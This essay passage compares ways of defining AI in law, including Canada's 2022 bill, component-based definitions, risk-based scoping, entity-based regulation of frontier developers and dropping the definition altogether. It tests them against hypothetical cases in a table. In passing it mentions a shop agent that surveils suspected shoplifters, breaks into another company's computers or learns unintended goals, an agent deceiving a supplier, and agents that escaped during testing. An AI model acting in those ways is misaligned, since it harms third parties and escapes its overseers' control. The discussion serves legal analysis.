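Lists of techniques tend to become outdated, as the EU found with the annex it abandoned. Weitzel gives the example of a law on abusive images that named generative adversarial networks, a common way of making images in 2018. The law would not cover the diffusion models that had largely replaced them by 2024. The words "another technique" protected the Canadian definition from this problem, but they also meant the list excluded almost nothing. A company that used an ordinary regression could not have told from the text whether its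 method was similar enough to the ones named. The definition's restriction to data about human activities was more likely to exclude a system, such as a program that predicts earthquakes.

The government later proposed to define an AI system instead as one that, "using a model, makes inferences in order to generate output". This is close to the OECD's 2023 definition without the objectives clause. The two definitions would probably have covered the same systems, since it is hard to find a system that infers in the OECD's sense but has no objective. But the new wording relied on "model", which is also hard to define. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD's 2024 memorandum alone uses the word in five ways, including for a component of a system and for a representation of the world.

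The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, so neither version came into force.

### Naming the parts

Sun and colleagues' own definitions also leave out objectives. For their general definition of an AI system, they shorten the OECD's text to a machine-based system that makes inferences from inputs and produces outputs that influence an environment, which they describe as a slight simplification. For practical use, they add narrower definitions that separate a model's trained parameters and architecture from the system around them.

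The narrower definitions are meant to show who changed what. If the school that marks essays with a language model writes its marking scheme into the system prompt, it changes the system but not the model. If it instead trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model, it changes the model, because the adapter's trained parameters work only with the original ones. A database of past essays that the assistant searches before answering is part of the system, while essays used in training are classed with the model. A regulator who finds a fault can use these distinctions to work out whether the school or the original developer could have prevented it.

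In September 2025, a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already produce such material and that their app merely gave people access to it. The court looked at what they had added, including their system prompts and safety settings, and concluded that the developers had shaped the app to produce explicit conversations. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, a court could reach the same conclusion without having to establish the model's objective.

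But a clear boundary can also leave a gap, because a company can keep selling one part of a product when a remedy applies only to another. Clearview AI sells facial recognition software that compares a photograph with a database of billions of faces. An American settlement restricted access to the database but left the company free to sell the algorithm. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia treated the stored face data as personal information and took a stricter approach. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to privacy law.

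The narrower definitions apply only to neural networks. Sun and colleagues chose this scope because such systems most need regulation, and they expect their framework to work for at least five to ten years. The definitions also leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system. Weitzel describes a Google project in which one program prompted a language model to write another program to solve a mathematical puzzle, tested the result and prompted the model for improvements. If the shop agent writes a program to follow suspected shoplifters and deletes it the next day, it is similarly unclear whether that program was ever part of the system the developer sold.

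Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, propose a definition that isn't tied to neural networks. An octopus can change its colour and shape but always has three hearts and eight limbs, and they want the law to rely on similarly permanent features of AI. They choose three: a decision model, data and an interface. The decision model includes a forecast and a rule for acting on it. A radiology program might estimate the probability of disease in each scan and flag those where it exceeds a threshold. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token and uses a sampling rule to pick one.

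Within these three parts, Tomić and Štimac identify nine issues for regulators, such as biased training data and the protection of children. A regulator could then deal with bad data in a consumer product without first classifying the whole product as high-risk. But the definition does little to establish what counts as AI, since a logistic regression with a threshold and a screen has all three parts.

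Tomić and Štimac explain that a decision model often chooses actions by optimising a loss function, which weighs possible gains against the losses from errors. This reintroduces objectives, in the mathematical sense. The description fits the radiology program well, because someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a disease than to alarm a healthy patient. It fits a language model less well, because picking a token at random according to its probability doesn't weigh gains against errors.

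### Regulating risks and uses

Schuett would not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. He proposes that a legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and that it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He thinks existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. He adds that replacing "intelligence" with "goal" just swaps one hard-to-define term for another.

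Schuett recommends that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and describe its main causes. These can be a technical approach, a use or a capability, such as moving physical objects. A law could combine them and apply, in his example, to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". A police force and its supplier could tell fairly easily whether such a law applied to them. Kaminski similarly advises lawmakers that the right definition depends on the legal harm they want to address.

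Schuett acknowledges weaknesses in each element. Reinforcement learning can train a harmless game-playing program as well as a dangerous machine. Industrial robots and vending machines both move objects, but their risks are very different. New uses will appear that no list includes. Combining elements makes a law more precise, but it also leaves more out. For example, a police force could avoid the facial recognition law by buying a system trained in some other way.

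The approach works for the hiring case if the law applies to anyone who uses a system to rank applicants, but if it applies only to systems intended for that purpose, the intended-purpose problem returns. The approach is harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. Schuett sees a similar difficulty with future AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, because its uses would be too varied to list and its generality too vague to define. He suggests regulating narrower capabilities instead, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

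He now seems to have overrated the flexibility of existing definitions. The OECD rewrote its 2019 definition after only four years, partly because of systems whose objectives nobody had written down.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company's duties would then depend on what kind of company it is, so no one would need to work out the objective of each product. California's SB 53 already does this in part, because its strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as the computing power used to train its models.

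The approach has an advantage when something goes wrong before a product goes on sale, because a duty on the developer to manage its risks could apply throughout research and testing. European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers agents that escaped during testing, since much of the Act depends on when a company puts a product on the market.

The US executive branch is considering a related proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The organisation would make rules that legally bind all frontier AI developers, and would enforce them directly. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the organisation or that its rules would be stifling.

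A law that regulates frontier developers still has to define who they are. If the definition depends on a company's models, the law must define those models by their generality, capability or training compute. If it depends on revenue or research spending, the law can avoid defining a model, but it may miss a small company with a very capable one. Such a law also creates no duties for a manager who ranks applicants with AI or a shop owner who uses it, so it can only supplement rules on AI use.

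### Not defining AI at all

In "When Not to Define AI", the final chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia recommends that drafters first ask whether their law's aims depend on a system being AI. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them whatever tool a company uses. Garcia also points out that laws that define AI often rely on other terms, such as "developer" or "consequential decision", to determine who has which duties. Those terms may sometimes be enough without a definition of AI.

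He cites early American telecommunications law as an example of drafters relying on the technology of their time. The law assumed that a network set up a dedicated circuit for each voice call, so networks that split data into packets were hard to classify when they appeared. A definition of AI based on one year's products could become outdated in the same way.

This approach suits the cheated supplier's case. If a rule against deceiving trading partners does not require intent, the supplier would not need to show that the haggling agent was AI or had an objective.

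It is less suitable for duties that apply before any harm occurs. A legislature that wants developers to document training data or test whether a model can evade human control has to specify which developers the duty covers. It could avoid the word "AI", but it would then need another description of what they build. Garcia accepts that definitions are often unavoidable and argues only that drafters should choose them deliberately.

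### How the alternatives compare

In a fourth test case, the shop's accountant uses an ordinary spreadsheet to fit a straight line to past sales and forecast how many umbrellas to order. The AI Act's definition doesn't clearly settle whether this spreadsheet is an AI system. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) lists basic data processing tools among the systems that the Commission's guidelines exclude, but lawyers still disagree about how much inference a regression involves.

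The table shows which of the four cases each approach would cover. The row on decisions uses the 2022 bill's definition and its list of critical decisions, on the assumption that the company is large enough for the bill to apply. The last row gives the AI Act's definition for comparison.

| Basis of the definition | Spam filter | Chat assistant ranking applicants | Shop agent | Sales spreadsheet | Certainty for companies | Likely ageing |
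|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | No | Yes | Only for decisions such as hiring | No, unless it scores people | Good for listed decisions; "decision" itself is unclear | Slow, but may miss new kinds of harm |
| Technique and output (Canada, 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Poor for simple statistics | Slow, because the list is open |
| Components (Sun and colleagues) | If it uses a neural network | Yes | Yes | No | Good on who changed what; unclear for an agent's tools | At least five to ten years expected |
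| Components (Tomić and Štimac) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Poor for simple statistics | Slow |
| Risk or use (Schuett) | No, unless named | If the law names hiring | If the law names what it does | No, unless named | Good | Lists need new entries |
| Company | Only if a large developer makes it | The developer, not the manager | The developer, not the owner | No | Good, except near the threshold | Thresholds need updating |
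| No definition of AI | Same rules as any tool | Same rules as any tool | Same rules as any tool | Same rules as any tool | No dispute about what AI is; rules on conduct can be vague | Very slow |
| AI Act, with objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Poor for simple statistics | Slow |

Canada's definition and the AI Act's give nearly the same results, although only the AI Act's mentions objectives. Removing the objectives clause therefore wouldn't make it much easier to decide whether the spreadsheet counts. The clearest approaches to the spreadsheet depend on who uses it and for what, but they also leave more out. For example, a law on hiring decisions doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

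Weitzel suggests choosing a definition according to which mistake would be worse. A law on autonomous weapons should probably err on the side of being too broad, because missing one could be disastrous. For telemarketing, a definition that is too narrow is acceptable, since a few extra sales calls do less harm than making every app developer pay for legal advice. The same reasoning favours different definitions for different duties. A company can easily accept a broad definition if it only has to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but not if it has to pay for months of testing.

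### Reasons to keep objectives

Asking about a system's objective can lead a regulator to the people responsible for it. The threshold in Tomić and Štimac's radiology program reflects somebody's judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a disease. A regulator who asks about the program's objective has a reason to find out who made that judgement, but a definition based only on parameters and interfaces doesn't prompt the regulator to ask.

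This is a better argument for making companies document their objectives than for putting objectives in the definition of AI. It is also weaker for goals that a model learns in training. If the shop agent has learned to please customers at the owner's expense, asking the question identifies only the people who chose its training data and rewards, and they may not have known what it would learn.

The argument from international consistency is stronger. Weitzel's survey found the OECD's 2019 wording in documents from Australia, Chile and Peru, and Costa Rica's 2024 strategy uses the same definition as the AI Act. A company that sells one product in several of these countries can analyse the definition once, even if its duties differ between countries. For this reason, Sun and colleagues reused as much of the OECD's text as they could, although they found that copying it had spread its ambiguities.

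Kaminski calls harmonisation a policy choice, and a country writing its first AI law could leave objectives out of its definition with little downside. Deleting them from an existing law is riskier, because lawyers would argue that the legislature must have meant to change which systems the law covers, just as they could argue that the OECD meant something by deleting "human-defined". NIST's version offers a possible compromise. It stays close to the OECD's text but doesn't limit whose objectives count or how anyone must express them.

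Objectives also describe agents better than they described the chat assistants that prompted the OECD's revision. It is hard to say what a chat assistant is for before a user types anything. The shop agent has a profit target from its first day and works towards it for weeks, choosing suppliers and prices. "Decision" describes only single moments in that work, and "trained parameters" would apply equally well to the same model writing poems. A drafter could be more precise by listing the agent's tools and how long it can act without approval, but the list would need updating as products change. A definition based on objectives also doesn't require a regulator to discover which goal the agent really pursues, since the owner's instruction to make a profit is enough.
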